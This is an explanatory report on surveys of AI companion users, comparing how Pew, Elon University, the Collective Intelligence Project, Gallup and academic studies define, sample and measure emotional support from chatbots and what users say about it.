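# Attitudes toward AI companionship: what surveys of users find about emotional and spiritual support

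## What AI companions are and how surveys study their users

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for company, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, whether or not its maker built it for that purpose. People tell these chatbots about their day, ask them how to handle a quarrel and act out stories with them. Some regard them as friends or partners, and some ask them about faith, prayer or the meaning of their lives. Psychologists, communication researchers and polling organisations survey users to learn how they use the chatbots, what they feel and whether they are better or worse off for it.

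### Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots

A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is designed for companionship. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five widely used apps and found that extensive customisation set them apart. Depending on the app, users can choose the character's appearance, gender, age and life story, and can exchange voice messages, pictures or video calls with it. Replika shows its character as an animated figure in its own room, with a diary, so that it seems to go on living while the app is closed. Other apps, such as HiWaifu and Linky, work more like a marketplace where users browse hundreds of ready-made characters. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025.

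General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, lack most of those features. Their makers sell them for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing code, and people who use them for companionship do so on their own initiative.

People confided in computers long before Replika or ChatGPT existed. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, told it their personal concerns as though it understood them, according to *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026). Experimenters in the 1990s found that people automatically apply social rules to a computer that gives only slight social cues, even when they know it is a machine. Replika appeared in 2017 and had more than 30 million users by August 2024, according to *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT followed in 2022 and reached 100 million users within two months. It runs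 on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies on almost any subject. When its maker, OpenAI, withdrew the model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily brought it back.

General-purpose assistants and companion apps overlapped in use. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and asked them to rank sixteen roles it might play, with 16 as the highest rank. ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" highest (an average of 14.2) and Replika users ranked "friend" highest (13.0), much as the advertising would suggest. But both groups ranked "advisor" near the top, and Replika users ranked "assistant" level with "partner". Replika users saw their chatbot as an assistant more than ChatGPT users saw theirs as a friend, a role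 that averaged only 7.2 among ChatGPT users.

General-purpose chatbots were much more common in a different sample. While developing a questionnaire for *Measuring Machine Companionship*, Banks (2025) asked 467 people who use AI for social purposes to name their companion. About 75% named one that runs on a general-purpose model, 20% named one from a companion app, and 5% named a chatbot inside a social media platform. These shares do not represent the population, because Banks deliberately recruited more app users after the first 400 recruits mostly named general-purpose chatbots. Banks added 100 people who used Replika or Character.AI and another 20 through Reddit forums. Without these additions, the general-purpose share would probably have been higher.

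Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot counts as an AI companion because of how it is designed and sold or because of how people use it. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) reserves the term for chatbots that users customise into partner-like avatars and that companies market for friendship, emotional support or romance, and proposes "intimate AI" as a wider label. This narrow definition excludes ChatGPT, even for someone who talks to it every night about a divorce. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) distinguishes companions from assistants by the relational purpose a system serves, since both increasingly run on the same technology. *AI-RP* (Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann, 2026) likewise includes general-purpose chatbots whenever people use them socially, whether or not they meant to.

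Defining companions by use fits the evidence better, because a definition by product would exclude most of Banks's respondents. But each research team has to decide for itself how much social use is enough, so who counts as a "companion user" depends on the survey.

### What researchers mean by companionship

*Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Measurement of Machine Companionship* (Banks and Li, 2025) examines what companionship with a machine consists of. It is a scoping review, a systematic search that maps how a field uses its concepts. Banks and Li began with 5,708 records of work published since 2017, removed duplicates, screened the rest and kept 71 studies. Of these, 45 were empirical, 23 were theoretical and three were interpretive criticism. Robots and voice assistants were the most common subjects, so there were fewer studies of text chatbots than the total suggests.

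Banks and Li found little agreement among 71 studies on how to define or measure AI companionship. Only 31 defined companionship or a related idea such as friendship, attachment or love, and just four of those called the relationship companionship. Many authors instead described the machine, for instance as something that provides comfort. The 24 studies that used numerical self-reports to measure people's experience covered more than 50 distinct variables. Intimacy was the most common, appearing in seven studies.

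Two studies can both report that users are "attached" to a chatbot without having measured the same thing, so averaging their results would not make sense. One team measured attachment as closeness and liking, while another adapted a measure of attachment to commercial brands. The largest group of measures, 28 in all, came from research on relationships between humans, and researchers often did not check that they work for relationships with machines.

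As a starting point, Banks and Li proposed defining machine companionship as an "autotelic, coordinated connection between human and machine" that unfolds over time and that the person experiences as positive. "Autotelic" means that the person values the connection for its own sake, and "coordinated" means that the human and machine do something together, even if they only talk or keep each other company. A single pleasant chat doesn't qualify, because the connection must unfold over time.

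The definition leaves out whether the machine really cares, which Banks and Li regard as a question for philosophy and ethics. It also leaves out the comfort or support a person gets, which they treat as a result of companionship rather than part of it.

Two of the definition's requirements are open to challenge. Banks and Li considered including practical motives but decided against it because they thought this would reduce the machine to a tool. Yet when Sahandi and Banks reanalysed the answers of Banks's 467 respondents, practical motives and companionship tended to rise together. The definition also requires a positive experience, which excludes people who feel trapped in a relationship with a chatbot, so researchers who study emotional dependence need other measures.

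### How the surveys work

Nearly all of this research depends on self-report. Each question or statement in a questionnaire is called an item, and many items ask how far people agree with a statement. For example, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), a national survey from Elon University, asked companion users how far they agreed with statements such as "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone." Researchers often number the answers, for instance from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). They may then combine several related items into one score, called a scale, so that the wording of any one item affects the score less.

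Survey answers reflect only what people remember, notice about themselves and are willing to admit. Rupprechter and colleagues criticise the field for relying on how interactions feel to users instead of recording what users do.

Small changes to a survey question can also make a trend harder to measure. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that about half of US adults use chatbots, a substantial rise since 2024. However, before 2026 Pew worded the question differently and asked it only of people who had heard of chatbots, so some of the rise may be due to these changes.

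Survey results depend partly on how respondents are recruited. Pew uses a standing panel whose members it recruited at random, and people could not sign themselves up. YouGov, the polling firm that carried out the fieldwork for Rainie and Husser, maintains an opt-in panel of volunteers who joined to take surveys, often for a reward. It interviewed 4,268 adult internet users and selected 4,031 of them to match the US population on gender, age, race and education. Exactly 1,000 of these qualified as companion users and completed the survey.

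YouGov then weighted the answers, which means it counted some respondents more than others to make the sample better match the population. If a group forms 20% of the population but 10% of the sample, each of its members counts double. Weighting corrects only for imbalances in traits the pollster has measured. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with chatbots than neighbours of the same age, race and schooling, weighting by those traits will not correct for the difference.

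Weighting also reduces precision. A simple random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. Rainie and Husser report 3.68 points after weighting, about the same as for a simple random sample of roughly 710. That margin accounts only for chance variation, not for any differences between volunteers and everyone else.

The data-based academic studies that Banks and Li reviewed used convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to reach, with between three and 1,381 participants. Researchers can use such samples to see which answers go together among participants, but not to estimate how common AI companionship is. The patterns may differ in other groups.

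### Use, attitude, felt relationship and outcome

Survey questions about AI companions cover four different things, and readers get confused when they treat an answer about one as evidence of another.

**Use** refers to what people do with chatbots. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they ever use them for companionship. These figures don't show whether people approve of the practice, benefit from it, or do it often, since "ever" covers both nightly use and a single try.

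**Attitude** is what people think of the practice, and it can be negative even in groups where use is more common. Pew Research Center found in the same survey that about one in five adults under 30 get emotional support from chatbots, a larger share than among older adults. Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that in June 2026, 49% of adults under 30 said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 23% said the reverse. Among all adults, the figures were 39% and 19%.

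**Felt relationship** is what the chatbot means to the person. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center classed 27% of adult internet users in its survey as companion users because they had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Only a third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, considered their AI a friend.

**Outcome** is how the person fares, for example in loneliness or depression. A strong felt relationship does not guarantee a good or bad outcome. Banks found that respondents' scores for machine companionship accounted for about 32% of the variation in relatedness need satisfaction, the feeling of being close to and cared for by others. The same scores accounted for less than 2% of the variation in loneliness, and this link disappeared in a second sample of 249 people.

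### Snapshots, follow-ups and causes

Most of these surveys question each person only once. They can show a correlation, which means that two answers tend to rise or fall together, but not which came first. The Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues surveyed reported more depression than the ChatGPT users, with average scores of 4.3 and 3.1. Replika may make people depressed, or depressed people may look for a companion and find Replika. The Replika users also had lower incomes and less education, and such hardship might lead both to low mood and to a search for company. Researchers can adjust statistically for income or education if they have measured them, but this cannot establish the direction of the link or account for differences that nobody recorded.

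In a longitudinal survey, researchers question the same people repeatedly. If loneliness rises after people start using a companion, that order is consistent with the use having contributed. But another event in between, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city, may have changed both. To deal with this problem, researchers can run an experiment in which they randomly assign people to use a chatbot or do something else. Chance then spreads bereavements, moves and low incomes across both groups. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between them at the end is good evidence that the chatbot had an effect.

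## Who counts as a companion user and how many there are

Published estimates of how many people in the general population turn to AI for company or emotional support range from 4% to 67%. A Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues found that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship. Rainie and Husser's estimate for adult internet users in the US is 27%. *How the World Lives with AI*, which summarises surveys that the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran in about 70 countries during 2025, reports that 67% of people in its samples used AI for emotional support at least once a month.

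Estimates for young people vary just as much. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported on a Gallup survey in which 33% of people aged 15 to 22 said they had an AI companion. Muldoon and Mullally (2025), in *Me, myself and AI*, reported that 79% of 18- to 24-year-olds in the UK had used one at least once.

Much of the variation in estimates of how many people use AI companions comes from differences in whom researchers surveyed and what they asked, though habits may well differ between countries and age groups too.

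| Survey | Respondents | Question or test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | 5,119 US adults from a randomly recruited panel, February 2026 | "Do you ever use" chatbots "for emotional support or advice" or "for companionship"? | 10% and 4% |
| Rainie and Husser (Elon) | 4,031 US adult internet users from an opt-in panel, May 2026 | Used AI for any of seven purposes in the past six months | 27% |
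| Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 people per round in some 70 countries, 2025 | How often they use AI for emotional support (the summaries do not print the wording) | 67% monthly, 43% weekly, 15% daily |
| Muldoon and Mullally (Autonomy Institute) | 1,160 people aged 18 to 24 in the UK, 2025 | "Have you ever used an AI companion?" | 79% |
| Gault (Gallup) | More than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, reported November 2026 | Whether they have an AI companion | 33% |

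A survey figure can double depending on whether it is a percentage of all adults or only of chatbot users. Pew first asked everyone whether they ever use a chatbot, and only the 49% who said yes were eligible for the questions about purposes. Of these users, 20% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 8% for companionship, which comes to 10% and 4% of all adults. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) cites a nationally representative US survey in which around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support. The comparable Pew figure is 20%, because it also covers only users.

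### How Elon's survey selects companion users

Rainie and Husser identified companion users in two steps. They first looked for adults who use a large language model such as ChatGPT or Gemini at least occasionally. People who used chatbots once a year or less did not get through. The remaining respondents then saw a list of things they might have used AI for in the past six months and ticked all that applied. Some of these were general, such as research or help with work. Seven counted as companionship:

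- amusing or entertaining themselves
- sharing thoughts and experiences
- asking for advice on personal matters such as relationships or life choices
- having company when they feel lonely
- discussing their feelings or things on their minds
- roleplaying situations they might face
- romantic chat

People qualified if they selected at least one of the seven items. Of the 4,031 people in the sample, 1,000 qualified and completed the survey (24.8% unweighted, 27% weighted).

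Amusement was by far the most common of the seven, selected by 66% of companion users. Because amusement alone is enough to qualify, someone who once asked ChatGPT for a silly poem counts the same as someone who confides in it every night. The published results do not show how many people qualified through amusement alone, but the share can be at most 62%, since 38% had asked for advice on personal matters, which also qualified them.

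Among the lightest users, who turn to chatbots only a few times a year, the shares who ticked each of the other six purposes add up to 56%. At most 56% therefore ticked any of them, so at least 44% must have qualified through amusement alone. This figure is rough because the group makes up only 8% of the sample, or about 80 people.

Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) nevertheless described the emotional or social involvement of the whole 27% as "significant." The screening questions did not measure significance, and some people who passed them rejected outright the idea of being personally involved with AI. One wrote of AI, "The idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me." The 27% is the share of adult internet users who had used AI for something recreational or personal at least once in six months.

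A broad screen has the advantage of including people who confide in a chatbot but would never call it a companion. It also affects every later percentage in the survey. For instance, 36% of Elon's companion users feel emotionally connected to an AI tool. That share would probably be higher if Rainie and Husser had left out people who only play with chatbots, though the number of connected people would be the same.

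### Matching Elon's figures with Pew's

Comparing similar uses removes most of the gap between Elon's 27% and Pew's 4%. Rainie and Husser's published topline, which lists the answers to every question, gives the share of companion users who ticked each purpose. Multiplying that share by 0.27 converts it to a share of all adult internet users.

| Purpose in Elon's survey | Share of companion users | Share of adult internet users | Closest Pew figure (share of all adults) |
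|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 17.8% | Fun or entertainment, 25% |
| Personal advice | 38% | 10.3% | Emotional support or advice, 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 8.6% | Emotional support or advice, 10% |
| Loneliness | 20% | 5.4% | Companionship, 4% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2.4% | None |

The figures for loneliness and companionship are close, at 5.4% and 4%. Elon's 8.6% for discussing feelings is also close to Pew's 10% for emotional support or advice, but the two are less comparable because Pew's phrase could also cover personal advice, which Elon listed separately. Between 10.3% and 18.9% of internet users either asked AI for personal advice or discussed their feelings with it, depending on how many selected both.

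For entertainment, by contrast, Pew's figure is well above Elon's. Pew's 25% for fun or entertainment would alone account for nearly all of Elon's 27%.

The Elon and Pew surveys still differ in several ways. Elon's percentages exclude adults who are not online. If 5% of adults were offline and none of them used AI, 5.4% of internet users would be 5.1% of all adults. Elon asked about the past six months, while Pew asked whether people "ever" use chatbots in a given way. Pew also asked for a yes or no on each use, while Elon's respondents ticked uses on a list. People tend to report more when they answer each item separately, which may help explain Pew's higher figure for entertainment.

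Even within Elon's sample, results varied with the form of the question. When companion users ticked what they had used AI for, 20% chose loneliness, but 38% agreed with the statement "I sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone." Similarly, 32% ticked discussing feelings, but 50% agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings. Agreeing with a statement takes little effort, and the statements had no six-month limit. The second pair of questions also differs in content, because only the statement includes personal problems. Depending on which loneliness question is used, the answers of the same 1,000 people give an estimate of either 5.4% or about 10% of internet users turning to AI for company.

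### What the margin of error covers

Chance explains part of the remaining gap between 5.4% and 4%. In a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the percentage as a decimal and n is the number of respondents. For a weighted survey, n is the effective sample size, meaning the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. Weighting widened the margin for Elon's companion users from 3.1 points to 3.68, so their effective sample size is 1,000 × (3.1/3.68)², or about 710.

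The 20% figure for companion users who use AI when lonely has a margin of error of about 2.9 points, so the true share is plausibly between 17% and 23% of companion users, or 4.6% to 6.2% of internet users. Pew's margin is 1.6 points for the full sample but only about 0.6 for a figure as small as 4%, which gives a range of 3.4% to 4.6%. The two ranges meet only at 4.6%, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the difference between the two estimates.

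These ranges don't include any error from YouGov's reliance on volunteers. YouGov weighted the sample by age, gender, race, education, region, home ownership and 2024 presidential vote, none of which directly measures how keen someone is on new technology.

Survey results can differ greatly depending on how participants are recruited. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compared two groups of US adults who answered the same questionnaire in November and December 2024. One group had 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies, and the other had 1,099 from the research company Ipsos and other panels. The Prolific group was recruited through the site's "Representative Sample" option, and both groups closely matched the census on age and sex. Yet 64% of the Prolific group had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the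 Ipsos group.

The two groups also held different attitudes toward AI, and the researchers could not explain most of that difference by age, sex, income, politics or experience with AI, so reweighting the Prolific answers would not have reproduced the Ipsos results. The Ipsos group is an imperfect benchmark because it also came from online panels, and YouGov's panel may behave differently from either. Still, a 35-point gap is far larger than a margin of error of three or four points.

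Pew recruits its panel at random, which protects against this kind of self-selection, but many people decline to take part. Of the panel members Pew invited to this survey, 87% responded, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it. Pew therefore also relies on weighting, although its weights include how often people use the internet, which is more closely related to the subject than anything on YouGov's list.

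### Who took part in the Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project recruits participants for its Global Dialogues surveys through Prolific. According to Simon Banks's *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (2025), an article published by Prolific, the company divides the world into regions and gives each a quota for every round that matches its share of the world's population. Where Prolific has many members, it also balances the sample by sex and country. In regions where participants are harder to find, it accepts people from any country in the region, first come, first served. Participants spend about half an hour in an online discussion, in one of seven languages.

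The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* draws on three survey rounds from 2025, with 986 people in March, 1,058 in May and 1,032 in August. The organisation describes its sample as globally representative. Quotas can make a sample representative by region, but these participants are all online, understand one of the survey's seven languages and have signed up for online research, so they probably use AI more than other people in their regions. About half said they choose to use AI every day, while about a quarter of US adults in Pew's survey reported using chatbots daily.

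The Global Dialogues figure is higher than Pew's 10%, even though it counts only people who use AI for emotional support at least monthly, while Pew's counts anyone who has ever done so. The subject of the question may explain some of the difference, because the organisation describes the behaviour as taking "emotional support or personal issues" to AI, and personal issues can include a dispute with a landlord. Real differences between countries may also contribute.

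Nobody can say how much each of these matters without a comparison sample recruited another way. The 67% is best read as describing people who take part in online studies rather than the world's population. Fewer people in that group use AI for emotional support regularly, with 43% doing so weekly and 15% daily.

### Surveys of young people

For their Autonomy Institute survey, Muldoon and Mullally also recruited respondents through Prolific. The institute is a British research organisation. Their report defines AI companions as digital personas designed to simulate social relationships, but the survey questions, as printed, do not include that definition, so respondents had to decide for themselves what "an AI companion" was.

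Many of the 79% of young people in the UK who had used an AI companion probably had ChatGPT or a similar product in mind. Only 3% of US adults in Gottfried and colleagues' survey used Character.ai, one of the best-known companion apps. Even among companion users aged 18 to 44 in the Elon survey, only 10% had used it in the previous six months. Companion apps may be more common among young people in the UK than among American adults, but the share using them would have to be many times higher for the 79% figure to be right under the narrow definition.

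When asked why they use AI companions, 66% of these young people said curiosity about the technology, 50% life advice and 45% entertainment, while 10% chose friendship. In a separate question, 40% said they had at some point asked an AI companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support, 9% had used one for an intimate, romantic or sexual conversation, and 7% had used one to cope with the loss of a loved one. Regular use was also much less common than the headline figure suggests, with 15% using a companion daily and 26% a few times a week, while 20% had tried one only once or twice.

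Gallup's online survey with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital covered slightly younger people and far more countries. Gault reported that 68% of respondents had asked AI for advice and 33% had an AI companion. In a survey by the youth organisation Young Life, more than a third of adolescents and young adults across 11 countries said they had one, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

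Respondents in the Gallup survey who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than the others, though this may be because lonely young people are more likely to look for company in a chatbot. Most AI companion users also had a strong in-person friendship. About 93% of all respondents had at least one, which leaves about 7% with none. Even if all of that 7% were among the 33% with an AI companion, about 79% of companion users (26 of 33) would have a strong in-person friendship.

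### Age, sex, race and education

Companion use differs most clearly by age. In Rainie and Husser's survey, 36% of internet users aged 18 to 29 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 were companion users, compared with 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 14% of those 65 or older. Pew found that use for emotional support or advice fell from 20% of adults under 30 to about 10% of those aged 30 to 49, although the two groups use chatbots at similar rates (66% and 61%). About 30% of chatbot users under 30 therefore use them for emotional support or advice, compared with roughly 16% of those aged 30 to 49.

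Elon's broad definition probably obscures some of this difference. Companion users aged 45 or older were more likely than younger ones to use AI for entertainment (72% versus 64%) and less likely to discuss their feelings with it (23% versus 37%).

The definition also affects the comparison between men and women. In Elon's survey 30% of men and 24% of women were companion users. Most of that gap comes from entertainment, which about 22% of all male internet users and 14% of female ones had used AI for. Discussing feelings was about equally common, at 8.4% of men and 8.9% of women, while about 7% of men and 4% of women had used AI for loneliness. Pew found that women were slightly more likely than men to use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and found no difference for companionship.

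Hispanic adults (32%) and Black adults (30% in one of Elon's two documents, 31% in the other) were somewhat more likely to be companion users than White adults (26%). Black companion users were also more likely than White ones to use AI when lonely (28% versus 17%). Only about 140 Black companion users took part, so the 28% has a margin of error of roughly nine points.

The lowest rate, 18%, was in a mixed "other" category that includes Asian adults. This is surprising because Gottfried and colleagues found that Asian adults were the most likely to use chatbots at all (70%, compared with 46% to 49% in the other groups). Elon's sample of companion users included only about 26 Asian respondents, too few to resolve the discrepancy.

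The share of companion users did not rise or fall steadily with education. It was 24% among people with a high school education or less, 31% among those with some college, 29% among those with a four-year degree and 25% among those with a postgraduate degree. Income made more difference to whether companion users turned to AI when lonely, which 24% of those with incomes under $50,000 did, compared with 15% of those with $100,000 or more.

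The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 54.5% of parents in its Global Dialogues used AI companions, compared with 42.2% of people without children. Having children may not explain the difference, because parents and non-parents also differ in age and, in a worldwide sample, may come from different countries.

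## What users say about emotional support

Most companion users in Elon University's 2026 survey said AI supports them, but fewer than a third considered it a friend. Rainie and Husser's percentages also include people who had only wanted a chatbot to amuse them.

### Comfort, advice and practical help

Of these companion users, 59% agreed that AI "gives me the support I need" and 51% agreed that talking to it helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset. Most of the agreement was mild, with 20% agreeing strongly with the first statement and 18% with the second. Another 19% disagreed with the first statement and 30% with the second.

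"Support" in the first statement could mean comfort after a quarrel or help with a spreadsheet. Someone who wants very little from a chatbot can also agree, since it gives them all the support they need from it. Among companion users aged 45 or older, 45% agreed with the statement, but only 30% agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings. At least 15% of this group therefore felt supported without saying they use AI in that way, so some of them probably had practical help in mind.

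Fewer people agreed with statements about what AI understands or feels than with statements about the quality of its answers. While 71% said that AI gives them good advice and 55% that it validates their feelings, 43% said it understands them as a person and 39% that it understands them better than most people do. 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being. Since 59% feel supported, at least 23% of companion users feel supported by AI without agreeing that it cares about them.

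Rainie and Husser also asked how helpful people find AI on eight subjects. Respondents could say that they don't talk with AI about a subject, and many said this about the more intimate ones. The last column below excludes those people.

| Subject | Very or moderately helpful (all companion users) | Don't discuss it with AI | Very or moderately helpful (those who discuss it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 82% | 3% | 85% |
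| Considering new ideas | 73% | 8% | 79% |
| Health problems | 61% | 15% | 72% |
| Personal decisions | 59% | 16% | 70% |
| Problems in life | 56% | 18% | 68% |
| Mental health | 50% | 26% | 68% |
| Social situations | 50% | 24% | 66% |
| Romantic or sexual relationships | 39% | 37% | 62% |

Among all respondents, 39% find AI helpful with romance and 61% find it helpful with health. This 22-point gap shrinks to 10 points among people who discuss these subjects with AI. About 21% of those who discuss romantic or sexual problems with AI find it no help at all, compared with 7% of those who discuss health problems with it.

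Good feelings after using AI were much more common than bad ones. About three quarters of companion users said they often or sometimes feel better (77%), motivated (75%) or confident (73%) afterwards, and 65% feel comforted, while 28% feel confused and 16% feel worse. Most of the positive answers were "sometimes"; only 25% often feel better and 21% often feel comforted. The question did not cover how long the feelings last, and it included every kind of interaction, so a person might feel better because a chatbot helped with a practical task, such as correcting a letter to the bank.

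People with few close relationships reported more support from AI. About a quarter of companion users said they had no more than two close friends or relatives. In this group, 64% said AI helps them feel better when stressed, compared with 42% of people with six or more close relationships, and 53% said AI understands them better than most people, compared with 30%. They may value AI more because they have fewer people to turn to, though heavy use of AI might also leave less time for other people.

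### What people tell only to AI

In the same survey, 39% of companion users said they tell AI things they would not tell other people. The figure was 45% among those under 45 and 28% among older users. Rainie and Husser invited everyone who said this to write about it and published a selection of the answers. The published answers show the range of experiences but not how common each one is, because answering was optional and the researchers chose which answers to include.

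Many people wrote about sex, health, money and trouble with a partner. Others told AI about a miscarriage, the death of a son or abuse. Some secrets were trivial. One person asked how to hide from a landlord that they had flushed wipes down the toilet, and another discussed recipes for dishes they pretend to be good at making. The 39% therefore includes both people who confided painful experiences and people who would just be embarrassed if a friend saw the chat.

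The most frequent reason for turning to AI for emotional support in the published answers is that it does not judge. Some also wanted to avoid burdening the people around them. One respondent cries to a chatbot "instead of bothering my husband and my friends and family." Others wanted to talk without consequences. A person with bipolar disorder described telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but not telling relatives, who would worry, or a therapist, who might insist on hospital treatment.

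People confide in AI despite doubts about privacy. Among companion users, 31% trust "completely" or "quite a lot" that their conversations are confidential, while 39% trust this a little or not at all. Respondents' written answers suggest that many worry more about the reactions of people they know than about who else might read the conversation.

### Friend, tool or something in between

How many companion users see AI as a friend depends heavily on the question. Rainie and Husser asked about it in three ways.

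| Question | Answer | Share of companion users |
|---|---|---|
| "I think of my interactions with AI as a kind of friendship" | Strongly or somewhat agree | 42% |
| "Do you consider AI to be a friend?" | A friend | 31% |
| "How would you describe your relationship with AI?" | "Somewhat like a friend or confidante" | 17% |

Part of the difference comes from what the questions asked. "A kind of friendship" is a weaker claim than "a friend". The second question also let people say that the relationship is more complicated than that, and 15% did, while 53% said AI is not a friend. The third question offered a middle option, that AI is mostly a tool but the user sometimes has friendly conversations with it. Of companion users, 38% chose this option and 45% chose "just a tool".

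The first question's agree-or-disagree format may also have raised the share who agreed. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, a habit researchers call acquiescence. Agreeing feels polite, and the statement gives only one side, so respondents have to think of the alternative themselves. Even a little acquiescence can change a result. If 31% of people really regarded AI as a friend and one in six of the others agreed out of habit, about 42% would agree in total.

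Researchers can look for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, by including statements that conflict. Among companion users who use chatbots daily, 84% agreed that they are open and honest when they chat with AI, but 41% agreed that they sometimes say things because they think AI expects it. At least a quarter of daily users must have agreed with both. Among people who use chatbots only a few times a year, the figures were 46% and 12%. Daily users were more likely to agree with each statement, as would be expected if acquiescence were more common among them. This isn't proof, because a person can be honest in general and still play along sometimes, and people who chat more have more occasions to do both.

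Questions with graded answers avoid much of this problem because respondents don't have to agree or disagree with a statement. Among companion users, 38% agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. When Rainie and Husser instead asked how people would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, most said they would miss it, but only 24% said they would miss it a lot. Another 40% said they would miss it a bit, and 36% not at all.

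Most companion users (59%) said they would rather talk with friends or family than with AI, while 11% preferred AI and 27% said they value both similarly. Users with no more than two close relationships also chose friends or family more often than AI (43% against 23%), but they were almost six times as likely to choose AI as those with six or more close relationships (4%).

Some written answers about relationships with AI fit none of these options. One respondent called AI "my only real buddy that won't betray me." Others rejected the word "relationship" altogether. One of them said they would switch to a better product without any feeling, like "upgrading your calculator," and another argued that relationships require feelings on both sides.

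Between these extremes, some people rely on AI for company without believing it is a companion. One respondent, isolated by illness, described AI as a product with no real thoughts or feelings but said it meets their social needs anyway. Another, who has no friends, chats with AI when bored but would probably prefer friends if they had any. A third uses it to vent suicidal feelings and reported feeling no relationship with it. A survey that used friendship to measure emotional reliance would miss this last person, whose need for support may be among the most serious in the sample.

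### Heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika

Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 ChatGPT and Replika users who were more committed, using the chatbots for more than three hours a week. The researchers also interviewed 15 users of each chatbot.

The two groups differed most in their feelings about the chatbot. Replika users rated their love for it at 6.6 on average, compared with 2.4 among ChatGPT users. This gap is 1.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary), and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Replika users also scored much higher on affective trust, which includes being willing to admit one's worst mistakes to the chatbot. But the two groups were almost identical on cognitive trust, or confidence in the chatbot's competence and advice, so Replika users' greater love for their chatbot evidently did not come from thinking it gave better advice.

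The groups had mostly similar personalities, although Replika users were more open to new experiences. Manoli and colleagues also describe the groups' mental health as broadly similar, apart from Replika users' higher depression scores, but the evidence for this is weaker. Replika users also reported more loneliness, averaging 4.3 against 3.3 for the other group, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for their many comparisons. The two groups may well differ in loneliness, because a study with about 100 people in each group would miss a real difference of this size more than four times in ten, even without that correction.

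In the interviews, people's uses of the two chatbots overlapped more than the marketing would suggest. Of the 15 ChatGPT users, 13 used it mainly as a work tool or assistant, but about a third of the 15 also came to rely on it emotionally. One man began confiding in it after moving to a city where he felt isolated. Another first asked it medical questions about his son's chronic illness and later turned to it for emotional support. Among Replika users, 14 of 15 mainly wanted companionship, but about half also used it for practical tasks such as writing or practising a language.

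All 15 Replika users reported mental health benefits, and many described quick relief from loneliness or anxiety. They valued a companion that is always available and does not judge or reject them. Nearly all said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allow, although several did not see why they should have to choose.

Many interviewees felt cared for by a chatbot that they did not regard as a person. Manoli and colleagues use the term "bounded personhood" for this pattern, in which people become deeply attached to a chatbot but resist attributing real human qualities to it. One divorced man described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with it, yet said he was "not ready" to believe that it has thoughts and emotions. A ChatGPT user who doubted that the chatbot is alive still hesitated to delete the app because doing so would feel like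 killing it. Interviewees said that the conversation feels real while it lasts and that doubts come when they stop to think about it.

Doubt can also be useful to users because it leaves them in control. One woman asked her Replika whether unconditional love should lead it to recommend that she delete the app. It replied that it wanted to go on holiday for a week or two. Heartbroken, she asked for forgiveness, then ended the quarrel by erasing the conversation from its memory, which she could not have done with a person.

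Only 28% of surveyed Replika users believed that any existing AI is sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences. Most of the others expected AI to become sentient in the future. Attachment to a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that someone is confused about what it is. However, about half of the interviewed Replika users attributed genuine human qualities to their chatbot.

### The people who stopped

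Surveys of current users are likely to miss people who tried AI for emotional support and gave up on it, a problem called survivorship bias. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot for comfort, and 60 find it helpful and keep using it. If 30 of the 40 disappointed people quit, a survey of the remaining 70 will find that 86% are satisfied, although only 60% of those who tried the chatbot were satisfied.

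Rainie and Husser reduce this problem somewhat by including anyone who had used AI for one of the seven purposes in the past six months, so a person who stopped in March could still take part in May. People who stopped earlier are missing, unless they still use AI for another of the purposes. The same kind of selection affects comparisons within the survey. Among daily chatbot users, 42% often feel better after using AI, compared with 6% of those who use it a few times a year. Frequent use may explain some of this difference, but people are also more likely to keep using AI if it makes them feel better.

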